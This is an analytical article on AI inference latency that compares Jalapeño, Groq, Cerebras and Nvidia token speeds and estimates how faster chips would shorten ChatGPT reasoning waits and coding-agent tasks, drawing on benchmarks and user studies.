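Groq 3 LPX is very likely faster than Jalapeño, at least on small models. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000, so the longer context didn't slow the system down. Jalapeño's best published speed is 1,459 tokens per second, on GPT-OSS 120B. Gemma uses all 31 billion of its weights for every token, about six times as many as GPT-OSS uses, so Groq 3 LPX was more than twice as fast on what should be the harder task.

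Speculative decoding could account for some of that. NVIDIA doesn't give the decoding mode for these tests, but it reports a median of 4,767 tokens per second when the same system and model answered coding questions. Ordinary decoding runs at about the same speed for any kind of text, so a gain of almost 40% on code, which is easy to predict, would make sense if a draft model were generating tokens in advance. If each pass yielded three tokens on average, Groq 3 LPX would be making only about 1,100 passes per second, fewer than Jalapeño.

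There is less evidence on Cerebras. OpenAI uses its hardware for an "Ultrafast" service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI*. That is close to Jalapeño's 700 on R1, but the two speeds are hard to compare directly because OpenAI hasn't published Sol's size and a commercial service runs under different conditions from a laboratory test. If Sol is much larger than R1, 750 is the more impressive figure.

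OpenAI has also demonstrated Jalapeño running one of its own models, which Shan and colleagues identify as 5.3 Codex Spark. In that demonstration, which was not a benchmark run, the model took 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens per second.

The table below lists each speed with its conditions. The last column gives any result for another system that is close enough to compare. Rows marked "none" can't be ranked against the others.

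| System and model | Input or context | Decoding | Tokens/s per user | Source | Comparable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, GPT-OSS 120B | 8,000 | Single-token | 1,459 | OpenAI | GB200: 535 |
| Jalapeño, DeepSeek R1 | 8,000 | Single-token | 700 | OpenAI | GB300: 169 |
| Jalapeño, Kimi K2.5 | 8,000 | Single-token | 694 | OpenAI | GB300: 182 |
| Vera Rubin, DeepSeek R1 | 8,000 | Multi-token | at least 350 | Ibarra and colleagues | Jalapeño: 700, but single-token |
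| Jalapeño, 5.3 Codex Spark | not given | not given | about 830 | Shan and colleagues | none |
| Eight B200s with TileRT, GLM-5.1 | 8,000 | not given | 340 | Shan, Nishball and Quilici | GB300, multi-token: 181 |
| Cerebras, GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | not given | up to 750 | TechRepublic | none |
| Groq 3 LPX, Gemma 4 31B | 10,000 | not given | 3,382 | NVIDIA | none |
| Groq 3 LPX, Gemma 4 31B | 100,000 | not given | 3,431 | NVIDIA | none |
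| Vera Rubin, Kimi K3, 1,024 requests | about 30,000 to 200,000 | not given | 50 | NVIDIA | GB300: 56, with 48 requests |

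## ChatGPT replies: when faster tokens shorten a person's wait

On DeepSeek R1, a lone user would receive 169 tokens per second from the GB300 and 700 from Jalapeño. Whether a ChatGPT user would notice the difference depends mainly on how many tokens the model has to write before the reply is useful. A person can start reading a short streamed answer at its first word, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens working through a problem before it answers.

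### Short answers already outrun the reader

Adults typically read English at about 240 words a minute, or four words a second. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so this is a little over five tokens per second. The GB300 already generates 169 tokens per second, about 32 times reading speed, and Jalapeño generates 700, about 130 times reading speed.

A 300-token answer takes almost a minute to read. Once the first token has arrived, the GB300 takes another 1.8 seconds to finish the answer and Jalapeño takes 0.4. On either chip, the reader has read at most seven words by the time the answer is complete. *Andes* (2024), which proposes a scheduling system for chatbots, assumes that users gain nothing from tokens delivered faster than they can read. *TokenFlow* (2025) uses a similar idea to score streaming services. The score falls when the first token is late or the reader runs out of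 text, and tokens that arrive too far ahead of the reader don't count in full.

An operator can use the spare speed to serve other people. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains that Andes pauses a stream when its reader has unread text, so the GPU can work on someone else's answer. At 20 tokens per second, the text would still arrive almost four times as fast as the person reads.

The R1 results suggest that Jalapeño would shorten the reader's wait for the first token by only about a quarter of a second.

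But faster tokens do shorten the wait when someone needs the end of a reply right away. A user can't run a 3,000-token program until its last line arrives, which takes 18 seconds at 169 tokens per second and 4 at 700. At the same speeds, an 8,000-token report arrives in 47 seconds or 11, which matters to someone who wants to skip to the conclusion or paste the whole text into another document. Someone who reads the report from the beginning gains nothing from a faster chip, because reading it takes 25 minutes.

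In a voice conversation, the wait before the reply starts matters most, because people speak more slowly than they read. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with virtual characters that replied after different delays. Of these, 31 favored the characters that took 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked the ones that took 6.5 seconds. Longer delays also made the characters seem less competent. A voice assistant that had to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning before speaking would take 5.9 seconds at 169 tokens per second and 1.4 seconds at 700, close to the two delays in the experiment. Recognizing and producing speech would add to both times. OpenAI already fills some of the silence. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the voice model it released in October uses short phrases to tell people when it is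 searching.

### A reasoning model makes the user wait for every token

Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer:

20,000 ÷ 169 = 118 seconds

20,000 ÷ 700 = 29 seconds

The whole 90-second difference comes before the first word of the answer, which starts at token 20,001. The benchmark's time to first token doesn't include this wait, because it ends at the first token of any kind, including a reasoning token.

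A GB300 with multi-token prediction reaches 300 to 350 tokens per second on R1, so it would need about 57 to 67 seconds. Jalapeño saves roughly half a minute compared with that system. These times assume that each system serves one person and keeps its speed as the text grows well beyond the roughly 9,000 tokens of OpenAI's test.

OpenAI has also shortened the wait before a reply begins without making tokens faster. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add more findings later. The user has something to read sooner, but must still wait for any conclusion that depends on the last of the reasoning.

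### Why more chips can't shorten one chain of reasoning

Each token of the reasoning depends on the ones before it, so extra chips can help this user only by shortening each pass. Speculative decoding has the same limit because each round has to wait for the previous one. Fixed delays already take up most of a pass, so adding more chips eventually stops reducing the wait.

More copies of the hardware would help with separate attempts. If the system runs 16 chains of 20,000 tokens on 16 copies, they all finish in the time one takes, and the system can pick the most common answer. This works when a single attempt has a fair chance of success. It doesn't help when the solution needs more consecutive steps than any one attempt contains.

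*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that many problems are inherently serial in this way. One example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbors' current states. To find the thousandth row, a computer generally has to work through the 999 before it. The paper hypothesizes, but does not prove, that mathematical question answering is also inherently serial. It also notes that its argument concerns the hardest cases. A parallel method may solve most problems that come up in practice, or get close enough to the right answer.

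Many tasks combine sequential and parallel work. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 tokens have to come in sequence, and five agents can share the other 15,000 equally. The longest path is then 8,000 tokens, which takes 47 seconds at 169 tokens per second and 11 seconds at 700. The gains from parallel work and faster tokens therefore multiply. Since October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro has been able to assign several agents to different parts of a task. Shan and colleagues report that the Jalapeño team also wants to learn how to make coherent use of a million attempts at once. That would depend mostly on throughput per kilowatt, while latency would determine how long each attempt takes.

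### More reasoning in the same wait

OpenAI could also keep the wait the same and let the model generate more reasoning tokens. In 30 seconds, a model generates about 5,000 tokens at 169 tokens per second and 21,000 at 700. The benefit depends on how accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured this for R1-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from the R1 family, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The times in the table apply the full R1's speeds to those results, purely as an illustration:

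| Reasoning tokens allowed | Accuracy | Time at 169 tokens/s | Time at 700 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4% | 12 s | 3 s |
| 4,000 | 48.2% | 24 s | 6 s |
| 6,000 | 52.5% | 36 s | 9 s |
| 8,000 | 54.8% | 47 s | 11 s |
| 10,000 | 55.6% | 59 s | 14 s |
| 12,000 | 54.9% | 71 s | 17 s |
| 16,000 | 53.1% | 95 s | 23 s |

In about 12 seconds, the slower system gets 41.4% of the questions right and the faster one 54.8%, a gain of 13.4 percentage points from speed alone. Given a minute, both can reach peak accuracy, and the faster system's only advantage is that it gets there 45 seconds earlier.

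The fall after 10,000 tokens is weaker evidence than the rise before it. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the drop from 55.6% to 53.1% amounts to about five of them. But the paper also reports that, at 16,000 tokens, almost three correct answers turned wrong for every wrong answer that turned right.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also describes a consistent finding that accuracy rises, peaks and then declines as reasoning gets longer. It adds that models tend to think too long about easy problems and not long enough about hard ones. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six models by prompting them for an answer at many points in their reasoning. Excess thinking beyond the point of highest accuracy ranged from 41% to 74% across the models, and accuracy at the end was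 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below the maximum. The method may overstate that loss, because picking the best point of each chain in hindsight also picks up lucky guesses.

If these figures applied to the 20,000-token example, stopping at the best point would save 49 to 88 seconds at 169 tokens per second. The upper figure is about what Jalapeño saves. But it is hard to know when to stop. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models would score higher if they stopped as soon as they reached the correct answer, but following that rule requires already knowing the answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* looked for signs that a model was about to abandon a correct answer, such as hesitation and switching back and forth. On problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, a combination of these signs caught 80% of such cases, and about a quarter of the warnings were false alarms.

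R1-32B is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may keep improving for much longer. The peak also depends on the problem. A quick factual question probably doesn't need 20,000 tokens, however fast they are generated.

### Do people mind waiting?

People sometimes rate an answer more highly when it takes longer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 US adults used a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first token and then produced 25 tokens per second. Each participant did three writing or advice tasks with it, then rated its answers on a seven-point scale.

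Participants rated the answers 5.8 for thoughtfulness after 2-second waits and 6.1 after 9 or 20 seconds. They also found answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.4 versus 6.2), but a 20-second wait made no significant difference. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 7% called it frustrating or disruptive.

Tan and colleagues found no significant effect on trust. The evidence that people trust slower answers more is weaker, and it comes from chatbots that display their thinking. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) saw the thinking time as a sign of effort, and those who used an expert-style chatbot described more trust in its suggestions. These were comments rather than a measured effect, and they don't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of seeing the chatbot's thinking.

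The differences in Tan and colleagues' ratings are small, and the participants had agreed to finish their tasks for pay, whereas real users can leave. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studies people who were free to leave, on a French government website called compar:IA. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can vote for one.

To save money, the site sometimes reused an answer that the same model had recently given to the same question. It chose at random whether to show a visitor the stored answer or a new one. New answers to these questions took a median of 4.3 seconds and appeared as the model wrote them, while stored ones appeared all at once in 0.3 seconds. The researchers had votes on 265 texts that were delivered both ways. Excluding ties, a text won 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters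 were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

This could be a problem for a very fast chip. At 700 tokens per second, a 300-token answer would appear in 0.4 seconds, almost as abruptly as a stored one. The loss of thumbs-up ratings would probably be smaller in ChatGPT, which normally shows one answer at a time. On compar:IA, the stored answer usually appeared beside one that was still streaming, and when both answers were stored, the loss was about half as large. The app can also easily avoid the problem by revealing the text at a comfortable pace while the chip serves another user.

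Slow streaming didn't earn any credit. In 324,029 conversations on the same site, Chen and colleagues compared answers that took longer or shorter than usual for their model and length, partly because of congestion at the companies running the models. Slower answers won no more votes, and visitors who waited longer were less likely to ask a second question. Each doubling of the wait cut that chance by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1%. Nearly all of the loss came from the slowest conversations:

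| Conversations, ranked by slowness | Median wait | Change in the chance of a second question |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest eight tenths | 10 to 40 s | less than half a point |
| Ninth tenth | 55 s | −0.9 points |
| Slowest tenth | 111 s | −3.6 points |

The changes are relative to the fastest tenth. Chen and colleagues also analyzed 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and found that delays made people less likely to continue.

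By these figures, cutting a wait from 118 seconds to 29 might keep some people in the conversation, while cutting it from 29 to 7 would hardly matter. This is a rough guide, because the ranking depends on how slow an answer was compared with similar ones, not on seconds alone. Someone who asks for deep reasoning may also be more patient than a visitor trying out a website.

### What happened when ChatGPT chose the slower model

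OpenAI had already faced the problem of waiting on a much larger scale. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, chief executive Sam Altman said soon afterwards that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

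On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the automatic switching for users of Free and Go, its cheapest plans, so they got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI said in its release notes that it wanted to maximize choice, and told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat. The Decoder, drawing on WIRED's reporting, cites an unnamed source who said the automatic switching had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question.

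The rollback fits the pattern Chen and colleagues found, in which the longest waits drove people away. But the account of it comes from one source, and OpenAI also had a financial motive, because reasoning costs more to run. We can't tell from the rollback how many users left because of the wait.

OpenAI's next changes suggest more clearly that users value speed. On 10 January 2026, it shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at the Standard and Light settings because, it wrote, "we observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut to Standard in February. By August, Plus and Pro users had a slider to set how much thought each answer gets, and free users were about to get a "Think" button (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026).

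All of these measures shorten the wait by giving some users less reasoning. A faster chip would let OpenAI shorten the wait without reducing the reasoning. OpenAI has said it may bring the router back for free users once the technology improves, and sending a question to a reasoning model would be much easier to justify if the answer took 30 seconds instead of the two minutes it took on the old hardware. OpenAI would also need to be able to afford this for free users.

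### Would ChatGPT get the same gains?

OpenAI claimed that Jalapeño's advantage "widened further" on its own frontier models, but it gave no figures, didn't name the models, and didn't specify whether the advantage was in latency, throughput or both. The day after the results, OpenAI (2026) posted a summary of a talk by Richard Ho that called the chip "already proven to make ChatGPT responses faster". The summary gave no numbers, and OpenAI hadn't started deploying Jalapeño yet, so the proof must have come from tests.

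Jalapeño's lead over Nvidia could plausibly be wider on OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI designed the chip with them in mind, but those models might still run slower than 700 tokens per second. Most of Jalapeño's time per token is a fixed delay in each layer, so a model with twice as many layers as R1 would take roughly twice as long per token, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 57 seconds instead of 29. OpenAI hasn't published the number of layers in its current ChatGPT models.

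The number of people sharing the hardware probably matters more. Jalapeño reached 700 tokens per second with a single request in progress, but ChatGPT has a billion weekly users. If OpenAI ran the chip at 169 tokens per second per user to serve more people at once, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take 118 seconds, the same as on a GB300 serving one user.

But a GB300 would also be shared among users. In SemiAnalysis's tests with short prompts, it handled thousands of requests at 59 tokens per second each, and at that speed the same reasoning takes more than five and a half minutes. Switching to Jalapeño at 169 tokens per second would save the user over three and a half minutes, even though both systems would be running well below their record speeds.

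## Coding agents: how much of a long task faster tokens can save

A coding agent usually writes a few hundred tokens, runs a command, reads the result and writes a few hundred more. A faster chip shortens the time spent generating tokens but not the time spent running commands, so an agent on a chip that generates tokens 3.8 times as fast may finish a programming task only about 1.4 times as fast.

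Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a bug. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, describe roughly this loop:

1. A program called the harness sends the model its context: the instructions, the developer's request, and everything the agent has read and done so far.
2. The model reasons about what to do next and writes a tool call, such as a command that searches the code or runs a test.
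3. The harness runs the command, often on the developer's own computer, while the model waits.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and sends the model a new request.

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call. Yu and Nathan count dozens of requests in a single bug fix.

The context grows with every step. If the earlier tokens' keys and values are still in the KV cache, the system has to prefill only the new part, which is usually the output of the last tool call.

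### The shape of the work

SemiAnalysis recorded its own employees' work to build AgentX, the agent test in InferenceX. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a proxy that logged over 8,000 sessions with Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tokens cost more than $3 million. The public test replays 393 of the Claude Code sessions.

In the replays on DeepSeek V4, a model with about 1.6 trillion weights, requests had much longer inputs and shorter outputs than in OpenAI's test of Jalapeño:

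| Tokens per request | AgentX, median | AgentX, exceeded by one request in ten | 8k/1k test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 88,000 | 272,000 | about 8,000 |
| Output | 413 | 2,200 | about 1,000 |

For the 393 sessions as recorded, the medians are 142,000 and 444. The median gap between an answer and the next request is 3.84 seconds, mostly spent on tools. About one in ten gaps lasts over a minute, and Quilici and colleagues suspect the agent was waiting for a person in those cases.

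Other records also show long contexts and short answers. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their everyday work. The median step read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 new ones and produced 214. Patel and Li (2026), in *Benchmarking Inference Engines on Agentic Workloads*, found that outputs in their company's own agent runs were typically 200 to 300 tokens long, and that tasks averaged about 20 rounds of tool use.

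### A task of 100 steps

If the steps run one after another, the time for a whole task is

task time = steps × (time to first token + output tokens × time between tokens + tool time)

The estimates of task length in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) add up much the same parts: generation, prefill, tools and network delays.

Take 100 steps of 413 tokens each, and assume 0.5 seconds to the first token and 3 seconds per tool call. On Kimi K2.5, OpenAI measured top speeds of 182 tokens per second on the GB300 and 694 on Jalapeño:

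GB300: 100 × (0.5 + 2.27 + 3) = 577 seconds

Jalapeño: 100 × (0.5 + 0.60 + 3) = 410 seconds

Jalapeño saves 167 seconds and finishes 1.4 times as soon. This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *f* of the original time goes into work that becomes *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Generating tokens takes 39% of the GB300's time, so *f* is 0.39 and *s* is 3.8, which again gives a speedup of 1.4. Even a chip that generated tokens instantly would make this task only 1.65 times as fast.

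The result depends heavily on the assumed tool time, and recorded tool times vary widely. Patel and Li found that tool calls typically took around one second. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median call took 0.3 seconds, but tools took an average of 16.8 seconds per step.

| Tool time per step | GB300 | Jalapeño | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 307 s | 140 s | 2.2 |
| 1 s | 377 s | 210 s | 1.8 |
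| 3 s | 577 s | 410 s | 1.4 |
| 3.84 s | 661 s | 494 s | 1.3 |
| 16.8 s | 1,957 s | 1,790 s | 1.1 |

Jalapeño saves the same 167 seconds in every row. Someone watching the task would notice the saving more when the tools are quick than when the task takes half an hour anyway.

A slow start to each answer reduces the speedup from faster tokens, just as a slow tool does. Quilici and colleagues say that in most production agent systems, 90% of first tokens arrive within a limit that falls between 0.2 and 5 seconds. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex took 3.1 seconds per step. With that figure and 3-second tools, the speedup falls from 1.4 to 1.25.

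Using the median output makes faster tokens look less useful than they are, because a few long answers add a lot to the total. If ten of the 100 steps produced 2,200 tokens each, the speedup would rise from 1.4 to 1.55. But the median understates tool time far more. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average output is two to three times the median, while the average tool time per step is 56 times the median for a single call.

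The time saved also depends on the starting speed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex generated a median of about 61 tokens per second once an answer had begun. Over the 100 steps, going from 61 to 182 tokens per second would save 447 seconds, going from 182 to 694 would save 167 seconds, and going from 694 to 1,000 would save only 18 seconds.

Few requests take a hundred steps. In Zhu and colleagues' data, about 1% of requests had more than 86 steps that followed a tool result. The formula also needs adjusting when an agent starts subagents, which each work on part of the task in their own context. If several run at once, only the steps on the longest path count towards the wait.

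### Where agents spend their time

Measurements of how agents divide their time between the model and its tools differ widely. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, ran Claude Code 144 times on real software problems, using two models. Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, compared three open harnesses on two sets of computer tasks and one set of research questions. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports an average for three coding benchmarks.

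The last column below shows the speedup that Amdahl's law gives for each result if tokens arrive 3.8 times as fast. The calculation counts all time not spent on tools as token generation, so each figure is the largest speedup possible.

| Measurement | Tools' share of the time | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, lowest | 13% | 2.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 2.4 |
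| Zheng and colleagues, GLM-4.7-Flash | 35% | 1.9 |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | 39% | 1.8 |
| Park and colleagues, highest | 48% | 1.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, all requests | 60% | 1.4 |

These shares depend on how fast the model ran in each study, and Park and colleagues mostly used a fairly small model on a single Nvidia H100. In the 100-step example, tools take 52% of the time on the GB300 and 73% on Jalapeño, although the tools are the same. Each further increase in token speed therefore saves less time.

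Zheng and colleagues' percentages also leave out the time needed to set up an isolated environment for each task and start the agent, which took 31% to 48% of the total time. With setup included, the model accounted for only 40% to 45% of the total, so tokens that arrived 3.8 times as fast would make the whole task at most 1.5 times as fast. Most of the setup time came from the particular container software and its large disk images, so a developer who keeps one environment open all day would mostly avoid it.

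Zhu and colleagues' data are the most useful here because they come from ordinary work. Tools took 60% of the total response time, yet the median request took 28.8 seconds of model time and only 0.3 seconds of tool time. The difference comes from a few very long calls, as those over a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. Faster tokens could therefore noticeably shorten most requests while barely reducing the total hours that agents spend working.

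Even in a request that hardly uses tools, the model's time isn't all token generation. The median Codex step produced 184 tokens, which takes 3.0 seconds at 61 tokens per second. Waiting for the first token took about as long, at 3.1 seconds. If only the generation became 3.8 times faster, the model's part of the step would fall from 6.1 seconds to 3.9, a speedup of about 1.6. (This combines medians from different distributions, so it's only a rough guide.)

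A faster AI chip also can't do much to speed up the tools, so tests that take five minutes will still take five minutes. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, testing code took 73% of the command-line time with one model and 45% with the other. Some of the waiting is avoidable, however. In Zhu and colleagues' records, Codex's tool calls took 418 hours, and the tools weren't running for about 78 of those hours. The researchers suspect that Codex spent some of that time waiting for permission to run commands.

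Agents could also take fewer steps. They averaged only 1.2 tool calls per step, and Zhu and colleagues suggest encouraging them to request several at once. An agent that needs to read five files could then wait for a first token once instead of five times. *SPORK* (2026) proposes overlapping tool waits with token generation. In its three tests, which didn't involve coding, tools took 16% to 37% of the time.

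Faster tokens may save even less time outside coding. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten kinds of agent and found that in five of them, tools and other non-model work took about as much time as the model or more. One agent spent 90% of its time running machine-learning experiments, so tokens 3.8 times as fast would speed it up by at most 8%.

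### What OpenAI did about the rest of the loop

OpenAI ran into this problem before it had Jalapeño. In February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex for real-time programming. Spark ran on Cerebras hardware at more than 1,000 tokens per second. Yu and Nathan put earlier flagship models such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 at roughly 65 tokens per second.

At 65 tokens per second, the model was so slow that nobody noticed the overhead, the work OpenAI's servers do around each request, such as checking it, converting text to tokens and finding the right model. At 1,000, that work became the bottleneck. The table shows the effect for an answer of 413 tokens, assuming half a second of overhead per request:

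| | 65 tokens/s | 1,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Generation alone | 6.35 s | 0.41 s |
| With 0.5 s of overhead | 6.85 s | 0.91 s |
| After an 80% cut in overhead | 6.45 s | 0.51 s |
| Time saved by the cut | 6% | 44% |

OpenAI started by speeding up individual requests around November 2025. Its engineers kept converted tokens and settings in memory, removed some stops along the network path, and made some safety checks faster. Yu and Nathan report that this improved time to first token by close to 45%, which still wasn't enough for Spark.

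The deeper problem was that the servers treated every step of a task as a new request. The harness sent the whole conversation each time, and the servers checked and converted all of it again, even if only the last few lines were new. This repeated work ran on ordinary processors and grew with the conversation. The KV cache didn't remove it, because that cache saves work on the chips.

OpenAI solved this by keeping one connection open for the whole task, using WebSocket, a standard web technology. The server stores the previous response, so the harness sends only what has changed. Some safety checks then process only the new text, and tasks such as billing can run during the next request. An early prototype treated the entire task as one long response that paused for each tool. It had very little overhead, but developers would have had to rewrite their programs, so OpenAI launched a version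 that kept the familiar request format.

At Spark's launch, OpenAI reported these reductions from the persistent connection and related changes:

| Delay | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Overhead per round trip between the harness and the server | 80% |
| Overhead per token | 30% |
| Time to first token | 50% |

OpenAI published percentages but not the original delays, so we can't calculate how many seconds faster a typical task became. Yu and Nathan say the work made agent loops 40% faster end to end. But later in the post they say early testers saw improvements of "up to 40%", so 40% may be closer to a best case than an average.

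These changes aren't specific to Cerebras, and OpenAI planned to make the persistent connection the default for all its models, so Jalapeño should benefit too. The changes may also have already made Zhu and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 seconds to Codex's first token out of date, since their records run from September 2025 to June 2026.

Spark also saves tool time because, by default, it makes small edits and doesn't run tests unless the developer asks. This leaves more of the checking to the developer.

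Spark is also the model that OpenAI demonstrated on Jalapeño at 1.2 milliseconds per token. Shan and colleagues report that it was running in Codex's command-line program at the time. With the same assumptions as before, a 100-step task would take:

- 985 seconds at 65 tokens per second
- 400 seconds at Jalapeño's speed in the demonstration
- 391 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second

For this kind of work, Jalapeño would be practically as good as a system that generates 1,000 tokens per second. The demonstration is the closest thing to public evidence of Jalapeño running a coding agent. It doesn't show how long a real task takes, because Shan and colleagues report only the time per token, not the context length, time to first token or number of users.

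### Why the 8k/1k test may not predict agent performance

The token speeds in the 100-step example come from a test with a single user and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, both favorable conditions. Longer contexts require reading more cached data for every token, and Codex's median speed fell from about 74 tokens per second at 12,000 tokens of context to about 55 near 185,000. Zhu and colleagues note that other factors, such as server load, probably contributed to the slowdown.

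The example also assumes that the cache works, but the 8k/1k test does not measure caching. On Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño took at most about 0.23 seconds to start answering prompts that averaged about 7,400 tokens. If prefill time grew in proportion to length, 88,000 tokens would take about 2.7 seconds. Recomputing the whole context at each of the 100 steps would then take about 270 seconds, more than the 167 seconds that faster tokens save.

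Real systems can fail to reuse cached input. Quilici and colleagues describe a version of AMD's serving software that found only 5.6% of the reusable input in its cache before a fix, and 96% after it. The old version had mostly kept the right data but couldn't use it, because a small piece that the model needed to resume from the cached input was missing. A test of unrelated prompts would not have revealed the fault.

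**Routing** can undo the benefit of a good cache. When a large system keeps separate caches on different groups of chips, it has to send each request to the group that holds that conversation. One GB200 setup running the model MiniMax M3 kept sending sessions to the wrong group, so it reused 29% of its input when it could have reused 96%. With slightly more sessions, its throughput was 40% lower than that of a simpler setup, and its slowest first tokens took over three times as long.

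**Offloading** means moving cached data from the chips' own memory to the host computer's cheaper memory while an agent waits for a tool. Chang and colleagues found that the cache for a single Claude Code session could take up to 11 gigabytes, so a busy system quickly runs out of room. In one of AMD's tests, reloading 32,000 tokens from host memory took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing them took roughly 2.5 seconds.

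Jalapeño is unusual in having less host memory than chip memory. Shan and colleagues list 1.5 terabytes of host memory for each tray of eight chips, which together have almost 1.9 terabytes. Quilici and colleagues say the usual kind of offloading works best when the host has 1.5 to 3 times as much room for the cache as the chips do, because the host keeps a copy of everything in the chips' cache. This kind of offloading may therefore do little for Jalapeño. The chips' large memory may also make it less necessary, and only a test with many long sessions would show which matters more.

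**Subagents** make the load uneven. About 44% of the AgentX sessions use them, and one request can start several at once. Each subagent starts with a fresh context that the system has to prefill, then finishes a couple of minutes later. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that this fills and empties the cache in bursts. A system that handles the bursts badly may evict the main agent's context to make room for a subagent's.

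Jalapeño's design might help with some of this. Many Nvidia systems use separate chips for prefill and decode, so they have to move the cache from one group to the other before an answer can continue, and longer contexts mean more data to move. Jalapeño avoids the transfer by doing both jobs on the same chips, but one agent's long prefill can then delay another agent's answer. SGLang, a widely used serving program, had this problem on AgentX, and its developers fixed it by making the system return to decode more often. Output throughput more than doubled, but the median wait for a first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

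Simplified tests hide this kind of problem. When Patel and Li replaced the varied sessions in an office-work test with copies of one average session, the measured throughput came out 10% to 20% too high. The difference was more extreme on AMD's MI355X chip, which could run Kimi K3 on short, single prompts from the day the model came out. According to Quilici and colleagues, the standard open-source software was unusable on realistic agent sessions for the first week.

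AgentX tests all of these things together. SemiAnalysis replaces the employees' text with synthetic code but preserves the length of each request and the parts that repeat. The replay sends each request only after the previous answer has arrived and the recorded tool pause has passed. It also starts subagents where the original session did. The test doesn't grade the code, as SemiAnalysis explains in *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. But running it on Jalapeño would provide the two numbers that the 100-step example has to borrow or assume: the time to first token with a long, cached context, and the time between tokens when other agents are using the same chips.

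Shan and colleagues hadn't seen any AgentX results for Jalapeño when they published their article on the chip on 25 August, only a day after SemiAnalysis released AgentX 1.0. As of early December 2026, OpenAI still appears not to have published any.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes another agent benchmark, which could also provide measured power figures. It replays coding sessions with an average input of about 27,000 tokens and measures the power each chip actually draws, whereas OpenAI's comparison used each chip's rated power.

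## OpenAI's serving fleet: what low latency costs and who gets it

OpenAI was looking for faster inference hardware before it had a working chip of its own. Reuters' *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2 February 2026) cited eight people who said the company had been seeking alternatives since 2025. Seven of them said Nvidia's hardware produced answers too slowly for some work, such as software development and AI that communicates with other software. The problem was most visible in Codex, and one source said OpenAI staff blamed Nvidia's GPUs for some of Codex's weaknesses.

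The complaint concerned a small part of OpenAI's computing, and one source estimated that the company would need new hardware for about 10% of its future inference. OpenAI told Reuters that Nvidia powers the vast majority of its inference and delivers the best performance per dollar. The same day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that Nvidia makes "the best AI chips in the world" (Gallagher, 2026, *OpenAI’s Altman Says Nvidia Makes the Best AI Chips in the World*). Both accounts can be true, because a GPU serving a large batch can be the cheapest way to produce a token and still be too slow for a programmer waiting for a response.

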